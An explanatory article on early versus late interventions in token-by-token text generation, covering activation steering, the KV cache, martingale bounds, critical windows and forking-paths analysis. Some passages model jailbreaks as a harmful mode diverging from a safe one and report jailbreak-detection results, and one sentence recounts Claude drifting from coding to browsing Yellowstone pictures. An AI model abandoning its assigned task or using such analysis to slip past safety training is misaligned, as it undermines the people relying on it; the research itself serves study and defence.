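# Early and late interventions in autoregressive text generation

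## How a model writes token by token, and where it can be changed

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It predicts each token from the prompt and all the tokens it has written so far, a process called autoregressive generation. A 500-token response therefore takes 500 successive predictions. The model cannot remove a token once it has written it, but it can write a correction later in the text.

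People intervene in text generation for reasons such as stopping a model from helping with a dangerous request, making it reason before it answers, or cutting short reasoning it doesn't need. They can intervene at the first token, the hundredth, or every token. If early tokens largely determine later ones, a small change at the start might have the same effect as a large change later, and a late change might not affect the outcome. Researchers can test this by applying the same intervention at different points.

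### From prompt to next token

Sebastian Raschka's explainer *kv cache* uses the prompt "Time flies", which for simplicity we can treat as two tokens, one per word. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. In Qwen3-1.7B, the small open model that Vitenko steered in *VERS* (2026), the vector has 2,048 entries. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the "residual stream". At each token position, every layer reads from the vector and adds its result back in. Information that one layer adds stays there unless another layer cancels it, so an experimenter can add a vector by hand halfway up and expect the layers above to respond.

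Each layer does two things. One part, the MLP, processes every position separately. The other part, attention, moves information between positions. For attention, the model computes three further vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query q of the current position with the key k of each position j up to and including the current one, and takes a weighted average of the values v:

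output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

d is the dimension of the key vectors. A token's key helps determine how much attention it receives, and its value determines what information it passes on. Information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so "flies" can use information from "Time" but not the other way around.

After its last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose "fast" gets 60%, "by" 30% and "away" 10%. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token, "fast". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after excluding some of the less likely ones. Vitenko sampled with temperature 0.6, top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the likeliest tokens, so at 0.6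 the three probabilities become about 73%, 23% and 4%. Top-k keeps only the 20 likeliest tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of the likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%, which in this case drops "away". About one run in four would therefore continue "Time flies by", and the model would choose every later token based on that different text. Because runs can diverge like this, a single response is weak evidence of what the model would usually have done.

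Once the decoding rule has picked "fast", the model doesn't process "Time flies" again. It keeps the keys and values of all past tokens, layer by layer, in a store called the KV cache, and the next pass takes in only the new token. This works, as Hugging Face's *Caching* explains, because attention never looks ahead: a token's representation stays the same however many tokens follow it. Engineers use the cache to save computation, but it also matters for interventions. If somebody alters a token's keys and values, the altered versions stay in the cache and no later step repairs them. (Some models do drop old entries once the text outgrows a fixed window.)

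### One position apart

The last token of the prompt is easy to misplace. It belongs to the input, yet the model's state at that position produces the first token of the response. Steering the state at the prompt-final token therefore changes the choice of token 1. Steering the state at token 1 comes too late for token 1, which the model has already written, and changes the choice of token 2. If a decoding step is one pass that produces one new token, the example runs like this:

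| Decoding step | Position whose state decides | Token produced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "flies" (prompt-final token) | "fast" (token 1) |
| 2 | "fast" (token 1) | token 2 |
| 3 | token 2 | token 3 |

Papers number these states differently. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) labels the prompt-final state h₀ and the state at the first generated token h₁. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) labels each state by the token it predicts, so its h₁ is the prompt-final state. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) also defines the state at step t by the prompt and the tokens before t, so its "first generation step" is at the end of the prompt.

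An error of one position can matter a lot in a short response, though it may be trivial in a long essay. When He and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to answer directly, its responses to GPQA, a set of hard science questions, averaged two tokens, so an intervention that started one position late would have missed half of an average-length response.

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) works around the same offset. The method edits the cached keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt. It targets the last prompt token, which in a chat model is often part of the template, such as the line break after the word "assistant". By the time that token has a cache entry to edit, the model has already computed its prediction for token 1. The method therefore appends a neutral token, such as another line break, so that the first prediction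 draws on the edited entry.

### The steering formula and its settings

Activation steering means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs, with its weights left alone:

h' = h + αv

The vector h is the state at some layer and position, v is a direction, α is a number that sets the strength, and h' is what the remaining layers receive. An experimenter has to choose the direction, the strength, the layer and the position, though a short formula omits the subscripts for the last two.

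Researchers usually find the direction by subtraction. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning models decide to call an external tool before they start reasoning about it. They recorded the model's state just before the first reasoning token, then took its average over runs that ended in a tool call and subtracted its average over runs that did not. Adding the resulting vector pushes the model towards a call, and subtracting it pushes the model away from one. As a check, they tried a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task. It flipped no decisions, so the effect evidently depends on the direction and doesn't come from just any disturbance.

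There is no common scale for the strength of a push. Esakkiraja and colleagues mostly set α to 4, 8 or 12, but used 10, 20 and 30 for one pairing of model and benchmark where the state vectors were much longer. Vitenko multiplies by the length of the state, h' = h + α‖h‖v with v of length 1, so α = 1 adds a vector as long as the state itself. The choice of scale affects any comparison of early with late pushes, because if the state's length varies from token to token, adding the same vector each time is not equivalent to adding the same proportion of the state. Strong pushes also wreck the text, so one can't simply raise α until something happens. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that the share of responses with no readable answer grew at high strengths.

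Most of these experiments use a layer in the middle of the stack or somewhat above it. Vitenko steers about 70% of the way up, which is layer 20 in the smallest model.

The methods differ most in where they apply the push and for how long. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a push applied once, at the final prompt token. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025), the push covers the last input token and every new token after it. Vitenko pushes only at paragraph breaks within the model's reasoning, and not before the 256th generated token. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) controls this with a switch in the formula h' = h + mαv, where the switch m is 1 or 0 at each token. A switch that responds to the model's uncertainty has to use the probabilities from the previous step, because the push happens midway through the pass and the current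 step's probabilities exist only when the pass is over.

Researchers can measure a direction at one position in the text and apply it at others. Esakkiraja and colleagues measured theirs just before reasoning began, then added it throughout the prompt and the response. Cox and colleagues measured theirs at the last prompt token and applied it at every later position, including those that produce the final answer. They acknowledge that part of the effect may come from directly biasing the answer token. Neither experiment shows what an early intervention alone would have done.

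### Changing the words instead

The other way to intervene is to edit the text. An experimenter can write the first few words of the response, delete a passage of reasoning, or insert a false statement. The model then continues from the edited text, computing its own states for it. These edits change whole tokens and remain visible to anyone who reads the transcript, whereas a direct change to the model's states can be as small as the experimenter likes and may leave the wording the same.

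*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) compares adding one token to a prompt with steering the prompt's existing last token. It proves that, under certain conditions, steering can make an attention head produce exactly the output that the extra token would have given it. Steering changes the existing token's key and value together, so that this one token can stand in for both tokens. The proof covers a single layer and holds the other states fixed, so it doesn't show that steering and prompting are equivalent over a whole response.

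### How a change reaches later tokens

If an experimenter steers a model only at the final prompt token, the first effect is on the probabilities for token 1. He et al. examined these probabilities for Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school maths problems. Without steering, the most likely first tokens were "$", "16" and "12", which look like answers. With steering at step 1, the most likely first token became "Let", a common way to begin a worked solution.

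The push also changes the cache. If it is added at layer 19, every layer above 19 computes altered keys and values for that position, and all later tokens can attend to them. Layers below 19 keep their original entries. A push added after the last attention layer would not change the cache, and neither would a direct change to the scores of candidate tokens, the approach named in the subtitle of *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026).

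The third route is the text itself. Once the model has written "Let", that token is part of the context and would influence even an unsteered model given the same text. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) makes the general point that generated tokens are both outputs and the material from which the model computes its later states.

These routes normally operate together, which makes them hard to tell apart. In one example from Zhu and Zhu, steering the model only at the last prompt token led it to open with "Sorry" and refuse a request for drug synthesis instructions. The refusal may have continued because "Sorry" was now in the text or because the altered state was still having an effect; Zhu and Zhu leave the question open. Experiments can separate the two. When steered and unsteered runs happen to pick the same token, only the cache differs between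 them. Copying the steered text into a fresh, unsteered run keeps the words without the altered cache.

### What "committed" can mean

Researchers often say a model is already committed to an answer, which can mean several things. An outcome is *predictable* if an observer can read it from the model's internal state before the model writes it. It is *settled* if nearly every free continuation from the current point reaches it. It is *resistant* if a stated intervention at a stated strength fails to change it.

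In one task, Cox and colleagues asked five small models whether sentences contained anachronisms, such as a man at Iwo Jima talking into his iPhone, and had them reason step by step before answering. At the last token before the reasoning, a simple probe, which measures how closely a model's internal state aligns with a "yes" or "no" direction, separated the eventual answers almost perfectly. Its AUC ranged from 0.988 to 1.000, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The answers were therefore predictable, and probably close to settled, because the early reading matched them even though the models sampled at random. Only repeated runs of each question would establish that they were settled.

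Cox and colleagues then altered the reasoning in 50 correct responses from each model. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed between 2% and 14% of answers, while replacing it with a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer without stating it changed 52% to 78%. It therefore makes little sense to call an answer resistant without saying which kind of change it resisted. In a larger reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, the probe still scored above 0.9 on this task, but steering along the probe's direction flipped hardly more answers than steering in an unrelated direction.

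Esakkiraja and colleagues could also read a model's tool-call decisions before the first reasoning token, with an AUC above 0.9 for every pairing of model and benchmark. The early reading matched the reading at the end of the reasoning in a little over 80% of cases, so some decisions that looked settled could still change. With reasoning switched on, steering at the strongest settings flipped between 11% and 79% of the decisions.

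Changing the first token doesn't determine the rest of the answer either. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports edits at the first decoding step on factual questions that models had answered incorrectly. The edits produced the right first token in 82.7% to 92.5% of these failures, but the full answer was right in only 30.5% to 38.0%.

He and colleagues suggest that late pushes may do little because the model has by then "effectively committed" to an answer. But they measured only resistance to one kind of push, which doesn't establish whether free continuations from that point would all have ended in the same answer. A late push could also fail because a two-token response has no room left for reasoning.

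## Why earlier tokens constrain later ones

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the tokens before it. Leaving out the prompt, for a response of m tokens:

P(t₁, …, tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × … × P(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

The chain rule of probability expresses the probability of an m-token text as the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it. Token 1 is a condition in every later factor and token m in none, so an early token has more opportunities to affect the rest. The formula doesn't guarantee any effect, since the probabilities for token 50 may be almost the same whatever token 1 was. Many simpler language models limit the effect by assuming, as *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) explains, that a token depends only on a fixed number of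 tokens just before it. If that number is less than 49, token 1 can affect token 50 only through the tokens in between.

Each factor also depends on one definite token, because sampling keeps one candidate and discards the others. *Why Do Few-Step Text Latents Fail When Image Latents Work?* (2026) reports that when Llama-2-7B carried forward a soft mixture instead of a single chosen token, a score for the diversity of its text fell from 0.541 to 0.135.

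### How the probability of an outcome moves

Take a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a response ends up refusing a request. Let pₜ be the probability of refusal if the model continues freely after t tokens. It must equal the average of the probabilities one token later, weighted by how likely each next token x is:

pₜ = Σₓ P(x | first t tokens) × pₜ₊₁(x)

Suppose a model is equally likely to open with "Sorry", after which it refuses 98% of the time, or with "Sure", after which it refuses 2% of the time. Before the first token, the probability of refusal is the average of the two, 50%. This probability is a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value. *BRIAR* (2026) applies the same property to reasoning. It defines pₜ as the probability that a partial solution leads to a correct answer, and uses the change in pₜ from one segment to the next to measure how much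 the segment helped or hurt.

The property holds for any sampling rule, provided that pₜ is defined under the same rule. Greedy decoding is an extreme case. It allows only one continuation, so pₜ is 0 or 1 before the first token and never changes. A tiny intervention could still change the outcome by altering which token ranks highest, so an outcome that is certain without intervention is not necessarily hard to change.

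*Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* (Zhu, Qi et al., 2026) proves a similar-sounding result about token-level prediction errors. It compares each sampled token with the probabilities the model gave beforehand and shows that the running total of the errors is a martingale. The expected squared size of this total is the expected sum of 1 − P(token) over the response. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the measured value was about 709, and the formula predicted 699. The total reflects uncertainty about wording, and a model may be unsure of its next word at every step even when it is certain to refuse.

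### A limited amount of uncertainty to resolve

The variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), is a convenient measure of uncertainty: 0.25 at even odds and 0 at certainty. For a martingale, it determines how much the probability can be expected to move. Given the first t tokens, the expected value of pₜ₊₁ is pₜ, so

E[(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = E[pₜ₊₁²] − pₜ² = pₜ(1 − pₜ) − E[pₜ₊₁(1 − pₜ₊₁)]

The expected squared change at each step equals the expected fall in uncertainty at that step. The expected squared changes over the whole response therefore sum to the starting uncertainty minus the expected final uncertainty. If the finished text determines the outcome, the final uncertainty is zero and the sum is p₀(1 − p₀).

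*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses this identity to test whether people change their beliefs rationally. In its example, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the chance of two heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the estimate drops to 0%, a squared change of 1/16. If it is heads, the estimate rises to 50%, also a squared change of 1/16, and the second toss then moves it to 0% or 100%, adding 1/4. The average total is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

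In the refusal example, the first token moves the probability from 50% to either 98% or 2%. The squared change is about 0.23, or 92% of the 0.25 available, which leaves only 0.02 for all later tokens combined. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that if an observer stops reading early and makes the best possible estimate, the extra expected squared error equals the sum of the expected squared changes still to come.

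Uncertainty resolved early leaves less to resolve later, but the identity holds whether uncertainty is resolved early or late. In the coin example, the second toss accounts for two thirds of the expected total. A response whose first hundred tokens restate the question may likewise leave nearly all the uncertainty for later.

The martingale identity limits how often ordinary sampling reverses course, but it does not limit the effect of a deliberate intervention. After "Sorry", the probability of compliance is 2%. A token that would raise it to 90% may well exist, but the model can sample that token at most 2.2% of the time, because otherwise the average over possible next tokens would exceed 2%. An experimenter can insert that token directly. The effect of an intervention depends on how it changes the model's probabilities.

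### A two-mode example

Suppose a response can follow one of two modes, A or B, which start with even odds. In one run, each token is twice as likely under B as under A, so after t tokens the odds against A are 2ᵗ to 1. A push adds 2 nats to the log-odds of A, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of A. This multiplies the odds of A by e², about 7.4.

| Tokens written before the push | Probability of A without the push | Probability of A with the push |
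|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 5 | 3% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The push multiplies the odds by the same amount each time, but the gain in mode A's probability falls from 38 percentage points to less than one. Restoring even odds after ten tokens would take a push of 6.9 nats. The late push does little for somebody who wants mode A, but if A is a dangerous behaviour, a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% makes it seven times as common.

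The steady drift towards B is consistent with the martingale, which averages over all runs, including those that drift towards A. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) proves the corresponding result for reasoning, that among runs ending in a correct answer, the probability of success rises on average as the text grows. In the "Sorry" and "Sure" example, the average probability of refusal after one token is 50% over all runs but 96% among the runs that end in refusal.

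This is an illustration with invented numbers, though its treatment of the push has some experimental support. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of questions answered in the manner of a persona, such as a psychopathic one. They then steered the model and measured its probability of giving the persona's answer to a new question. Their formula is

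log-odds of the persona = am + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the strength of steering, N is the number of examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Steering adds a constant to the log-odds and context adds evidence, as in the two-mode example. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the measurements.

The match is incomplete because Bigelow and colleagues supplied the context, whereas in the example the model writes it. The formula also failed at large steering strengths, so a late push of 6.9 nats may not be possible. Steering had no clear effect on one small model, phi-4-mini. The example also assumes that the effect of a brief push lasts after the push ends.

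Evidence may also accumulate more slowly than in the example. In the formula, each additional example adds less than the one before. If evidence for B grew with the square root of the number of tokens, A would still have a 10% chance after ten tokens, and the push would raise it to 45%, a gain of 35 points, which is almost as large as at the start.

Other changes would break the pattern altogether:

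- A single later token that favoured A by about 1,000 to 1 would cancel the first ten tokens and make the run as sensitive to a push as it was at the start.
- If the run had a 5% chance of switching modes after every token, the probability of currently being in A would level off near 9%. The same push would raise it to about 44% however late it came, although later switches could undo the gain.
- A push that grew by 0.69 nats with each token would keep pace with the evidence and raise A to 88% at every step.

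A push has the most effect when the odds are near even. In this example that is at the start, but only because the modes begin equally likely. If the prompt strongly favours B and the odds become even halfway through, a push towards A has the most effect at that point.

### Critical windows

*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) develops a more general theory of when an outcome becomes fixed. It starts from a simple experiment in which the last part of a finished response is deleted and the model writes a new ending. If a story about a cat loses only its last sentence, the new version will probably still be about a cat, but if the deletion starts before the cat first appears, the new version may be about a dog.

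They treat the model's responses as a mixture of groups, or modes, such as safe and harmful answers or right and wrong ones. For each mode, they consider the distribution of the first n tokens. They compare distributions by total variation distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. For two modes A and B, a small tolerance ε defines a *critical window* for A:

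- The window opens at the largest n for which the beginnings of A responses are still within ε of the beginnings of responses in general.
- It closes at the smallest n for which the beginnings of A and B responses are at least 1 − ε² apart.

If the experimenter cuts the response before the opening point and regenerates the rest, the new response is approximately a fresh draw from both modes. If the cut comes after the closing point, the new response is approximately a draw from A alone. More generally, the theory describes narrowing from a larger set of modes to a smaller one, so a response can pass through several windows.

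The proof has two main steps. When two sets of beginnings are nearly indistinguishable, the endings that the model writes for them must be nearly indistinguishable too, because the model has only the beginnings to work from. When a beginning almost certainly belongs to A, Bayes' rule gives the other modes almost no weight in the continuation. Li and colleagues bound the total error by

ε × (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

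where W is the combined weight of the modes outside the set that the new responses should match, divided by the weight of those inside it. With two equally common modes the multiplier is 1.7. For a harmful mode that makes up 1% of responses, W is 99 and the multiplier is about 71, so a useful guarantee requires a much cleaner separation. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the text or on a particular kind of distribution. But the modes may not separate in the required order, in which case, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, it gives no information.

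#### Harmful and safe responses

A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets round a model's safety training. Their model of a jailbreak has a safe mode and a harmful mode. The two are indistinguishable up to some token and almost completely separate k tokens later, so the window is k tokens wide. They place the window at the very beginning of the response because they assume that every safe response opens with some form of refusal.

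Under the same model, the window can also come late in a response. In an Anthropic demonstration, Claude was writing code and suddenly started looking at pictures of Yellowstone National Park. Li and colleagues represent coding and browsing as two modes that are identical until Claude first turns to the pictures. In their theory, the window's position depends on where the modes diverge, which can be anywhere in a response.

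Developers may also be able to keep a harmful opening from settling the outcome by training the model on examples that start with harmful text and then correct it. Harmful openings then occur in the safe mode too, so each harmful token is weaker evidence against that mode. In the two-mode example, suppose this training lowered each token's evidence for B from 2:1 to 1.2:1. After ten tokens, A would have a 14% chance instead of 0.1%, and the 2-nat push would raise it to 54%. Li and colleagues propose this mechanism to explain why an earlier safety-training method worked, but they didn't train a model to test it.

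#### A maths problem as a random walk

In another example, a model solving a maths problem adds +1 or −1 to a running total at each step. It succeeds if the total reaches a target number A and fails if the total reaches −A. Each step is +1 with probability 0.5 + Δ in a strong problem-solving mode and 0.5 − Δ in a weak mode. The mode does not change during the attempt.

A single step gives little evidence about the mode. Over n steps, however, the gap between the modes' average totals grows in proportion to nΔ, while random variation grows only with √n, so the gap dominates once n is somewhat larger than 1/Δ². With Δ = 0.1, an observer who guessed the mode from the sign of the total would be right about 98% of the time after 100 steps. Halving Δ would raise the number of steps needed for the same accuracy to about 400. The width of the window is therefore of order 1/Δ², regardless of the solution's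 length. The same 100 steps would be half of a 200-step solution but only 1% of a 10,000-step one.

The window may still be long in practice. The proof takes Δ below 0.005 and requires a very small ε, and with those values its formula gives a window of at least 180,000 steps. That figure is conservative because the proof requires near-perfect separation, but the result is better evidence for the 1/Δ² scaling than for any particular number of tokens. The example also locates only the point where the mode becomes clear, and even then a strong solver can make mistakes and fail to reach the answer.

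### How far the assumptions hold

Researchers can easily define modes by sorting finished responses into right and wrong, but it's much harder to show that the modes separate abruptly. Li and colleagues tested a case where they knew the points of separation. They had Llama-3.1-8B fill in five blanks in order, with choices such as "Pirate" or "Ninja" and "Dog" or "Cat", and generated 10,000 responses. The probability of recovering the original answers jumped exactly where the competing answers first differed, so each blank had its own window. The opening word, "The", was the same for either option and determined none of the answers. The start of "Pirate" or "Ninja" determined the first answer and left the other four open.

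The pattern is less clear in ordinary reasoning. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the researchers looked for points where keeping slightly more of a response before regenerating the rest raised the chance of reaching the same answer by more than 50 percentage points. These jumps appeared in 42.2% of responses from Llama, 30.2% from Phi-3 and 16.6% from Qwen. Most responses had no jump that large, possibly because the answer was nearly certain from the start or became so gradually.

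The jailbreak example assumes that almost no harmful opening could occur in the safe mode. But a model's softmax gives every token some probability, so an opening can be very rare in a mode without being impossible. Decoding rules such as top-p remove the rarest tokens, but a practical version of the theory still has to allow for a small overlap between modes. Because of that overlap, an unlikely correction can return the response to the safe mode.

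Li and colleagues also tried to use the modes to detect jailbreaks. They used a version of Llama trained not to refuse as a stand-in for the harmful mode, and compared the probabilities that it and the ordinary model gave to the same text. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the comparison caught at most 10% of any type of attack. A detector trained on the model's internal states caught between 66% and 100%. Li and colleagues suggest that the altered model may be a poor stand-in for the harmful mode, which would explain the result without refuting the theory. Still, the result gives little direct support for the two-mode description of jailbreaks.

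The theorem describes a model continuing from its own text, which is its biggest limitation for studying interventions. An extension covers text inserted by someone else, but only if that text is equally likely under every mode. Text meant to push the model towards one mode violates that condition by design. The theory can show where ordinary sampling narrows the possibilities, but experiments are needed to establish whether a push works better before that point than after it.

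### Text that isn't written from left to right

The theory comes from work on image diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. *Critical windows* (2024) examines narrow intervals in that process when particular features of the picture are determined. Text diffusion models work similarly. They typically start with every position masked or scrambled and refine all of them in parallel, so a step affects the whole text, not just the next token.

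In these models, different attributes can emerge at different times. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) tracked internal features associated with topic, sentiment and style in four models. In MDLM, a 124-million-parameter model, the topic features reached half their eventual growth after 2% of the process, and the sentiment features after 23%. In DREAM, a 7-billion-parameter model, all the growth came in the final quarter. These measurements show when the features appear. Restarting the process from each point and checking whether the attribute survives would give stronger evidence of when the attribute is settled.

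Zhou and colleagues then concentrated their steering on the steps where each attribute was emerging. Across their tests, this gave a better balance between control and text quality than steering equally at every step. Their mathematical analysis predicts the largest benefit when the ratio between steering's effect on an attribute and the damage it causes varies greatly from step to step. If the ratio never changes, uniform steering is the best schedule. For DREAM, steering early would mostly miss the period when the attributes form.

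The martingale argument applies to text diffusion too. *Just on Time* (2026) proves that if a model fills masked positions one at a time using exact conditional probabilities, the order doesn't affect the distribution of finished texts. An event's probability is still a martingale as the text fills in, so its expected squared changes still sum to p(1 − p). But the order determines which positions resolve the uncertainty. For example, if the model fills in the last word first, that word constrains the opening.

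## Finding the tokens at which an outcome is decided

Researchers can find out when a response's outcome became likely by cutting the response at a token, letting the model finish it many times, and counting the final results. Repeating this at every token shows how the outcome distribution changes along the response, and a sudden change marks a forking point. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method as Forking Paths Analysis.

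### Branching at every token

The method has five steps:

1. The model writes one response, usually by greedy decoding. This is the base path.
2. At each position t, the researchers list the tokens that the model could plausibly have written there. Bigelow and colleagues took up to ten, each with a probability of at least 5%.
3. For each candidate token w, they keep the base path before t, add w, and sample S continuations to the end. In the 2024 experiments S was 30.
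4. They extract the final answer from every continuation. The shares of the different answers form the distribution oₜ,w.
5. They average over the candidates, weighting each by its probability, and look for jumps in the result:

oₜ = Σ_w P(w | prefix) × oₜ,w

Suppose Ann has four bags of three apples and eight loose ones, and the model has to say how many apples she has. The right answer is 20. The base path so far reads "Ann has 12 apples", and the researchers sample 20 continuations for each of three possible next tokens. The counts in this example are invented.

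| Next token | Probability | Ends in 20 | Ends in 12 | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in" (base path) | 60% | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| "." | 30% | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| "," | 10% | 8 | 10 | 2 |

After "in", the model usually writes "in her bags" and then adds the loose apples. After a full stop, it tends to leave them out. Before the model chooses this token, the probability that it will answer 20 is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 61%, with 35% for 12 and 4% for other answers. Once it has written "in", these probabilities are 90%, 10% and 0%. The total variation distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ × (0.29 + 0.25 + 0.04) = 0.29.

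The distance between the "in" branch and the "." branch is 0.80, much larger than the jump along the base path. The jump is smaller because the earlier distribution already gave the "in" branch a weight of 60%. In general, a token with probability P can't move the outcome distribution by more than 1 − P, so writing a near-certain token barely changes the distribution, even where inserting a different token would change it substantially.

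Bigelow and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-3.5, with 30 questions from each of seven tasks. To find jumps, they measured how far each oₜ lay from the starting distribution and fitted a statistical model that splits the resulting series of distances into segments. They counted a response as having a change point if the evidence for at least one was more than nine times the evidence for none.

In one question, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Its likeliest final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token. There it wrote "Mia", for Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967, and the distribution collapsed onto her. Some forks occurred at tokens that look trivial. In a maths problem, the likeliest final answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket and $504 if it wrote "by" instead. (The correct answer was 21.)

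They also estimated how often an ordinary sampled run would take a branch with a very different outcome. At each token, they added up the probabilities of the alternatives that would greatly shift the outcome distribution (by about 42 percentage points when there are two possible answers). These risks accumulate, so a response with ten positions that each carry a 10% risk has a 35% chance of reaching the end without such a shift. For GPT-3.5, the average chance ranged from 13% to 33%, depending on the task.

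In GPT-3.5, a token's probability was almost unrelated to whether it was a change point, and the slight correlation was positive. Improbable tokens were therefore no more likely than probable ones to be forks. The fork in the apple example is also the most probable token at its position.

### False forks and missed forks

With few continuations, chance alone produces jumps in the estimated probability of an outcome. Suppose the true probability stays at 50% throughout a 200-token response. With 20 continuations per token, neighbouring estimates will differ by 25 percentage points or more about 15% of the time, producing about 30 false jumps. With 200 continuations per token, differences that large would almost never occur.

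*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the apparent movement is noise. An autonomous AI agent did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. The study used 100 multiple-choice exam questions from tinyMMLU and two models with 8 billion parameters. It resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, at every token. It resampled DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, at every sentence because its responses are longer. With 200 continuations for each candidate, the data came to 1.77 billion tokens.

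Sampling noise should shrink in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of continuations per candidate, so quadrupling S should halve the noise. This predicts a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot, and the slope measured for two questions with 1,000 continuations per candidate was −0.49. As the noise averaged out, the outcome distributions were flat or drifted slowly over long stretches and changed sharply at a few forking points.

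The 2024 paper described GPT-3.5's behaviour as chaotic, but some of the apparent chaos was probably noise. The paper found similar numbers of change points with 10 to 20 continuations as with 30, but the smaller samples were subsets of the same data, so they could have reproduced some of the same errors.

Researchers can also use fewer samples by pooling neighbouring positions within a stable stretch. *Forking Fast* first locates the breaks and then averages within each stretch. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, this improved accuracy as much as collecting 3.3 times as many samples. At the largest forks, where the distribution moved by more than 0.20, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones.

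Another way to use fewer samples is to skip positions, but this can hide forks. When only every 16th token is sampled, a jump at one token looks the same as a gradual change over 16, and two opposite jumps between sampled positions may not show up at all. In the Llama data, with 30 continuations per candidate, the average error within ten tokens of a fork rose from 0.067 at a spacing of four tokens to 0.094 at eight and 0.159 at 16. At wider spacings the error levelled off, because the analysis had already effectively missed the fork.

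A stricter threshold can remove some false forks. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for tokens at which the probability of a correct answer drops sharply. They sampled 64 continuations at every token of maths solutions by seven models, and counted a drop as a cliff if it exceeded

0.1 + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/64 + p′(1 − p′)/64)

where p and p′ are the estimated probabilities of success before and after the token. In one solution, the estimate fell from 69% to 34%. The threshold for that pair is 24 percentage points, so the 35-point drop qualifies.

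Depending on the model, between 38% and 82% of the cliff tokens were the model's top choice. This fits the weak link with token probability in GPT-3.5, but some of the cliffs can't be real. In Qwen3-8B, 48% of the cliffs were at tokens the model had given a probability above 99%. Such a token can lower the chance of success by at most one percentage point, far below the threshold. These cliffs are most likely noise, since even at this threshold, a solution whose chance of success stayed at 50% would produce about one false cliff every 300 tokens.

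Many of the other cliffs seem to be real. Ko and colleagues took incorrect solutions with at least one cliff and sampled new continuations, which noise in the original estimates could not have affected. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, a set of grade-school maths problems, 60% of continuations starting just before the first cliff token reached the right answer, compared with 23% of those starting just after it. But across all models, 32% of solutions with a cliff still ended correctly. The solution that fell from 69% to 34% later dropped to 16%, then recovered to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and started to correct its arithmetic.

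### Plans, doubts and calculations

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, so researchers often resample at each sentence rather than at each token. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard maths problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after it. When a model rewrites a sentence, it often says the same thing in other words, which doesn't test whether the idea mattered. They therefore kept only the rewrites with a different meaning, as judged by a similarity score below 0.8. They then calculated the sentence's counterfactual importance:

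importance = KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence)

KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If answers split 90 to 10 between two options after the original sentence, but 50 to 50 after a different sentence, the original sentence's importance is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

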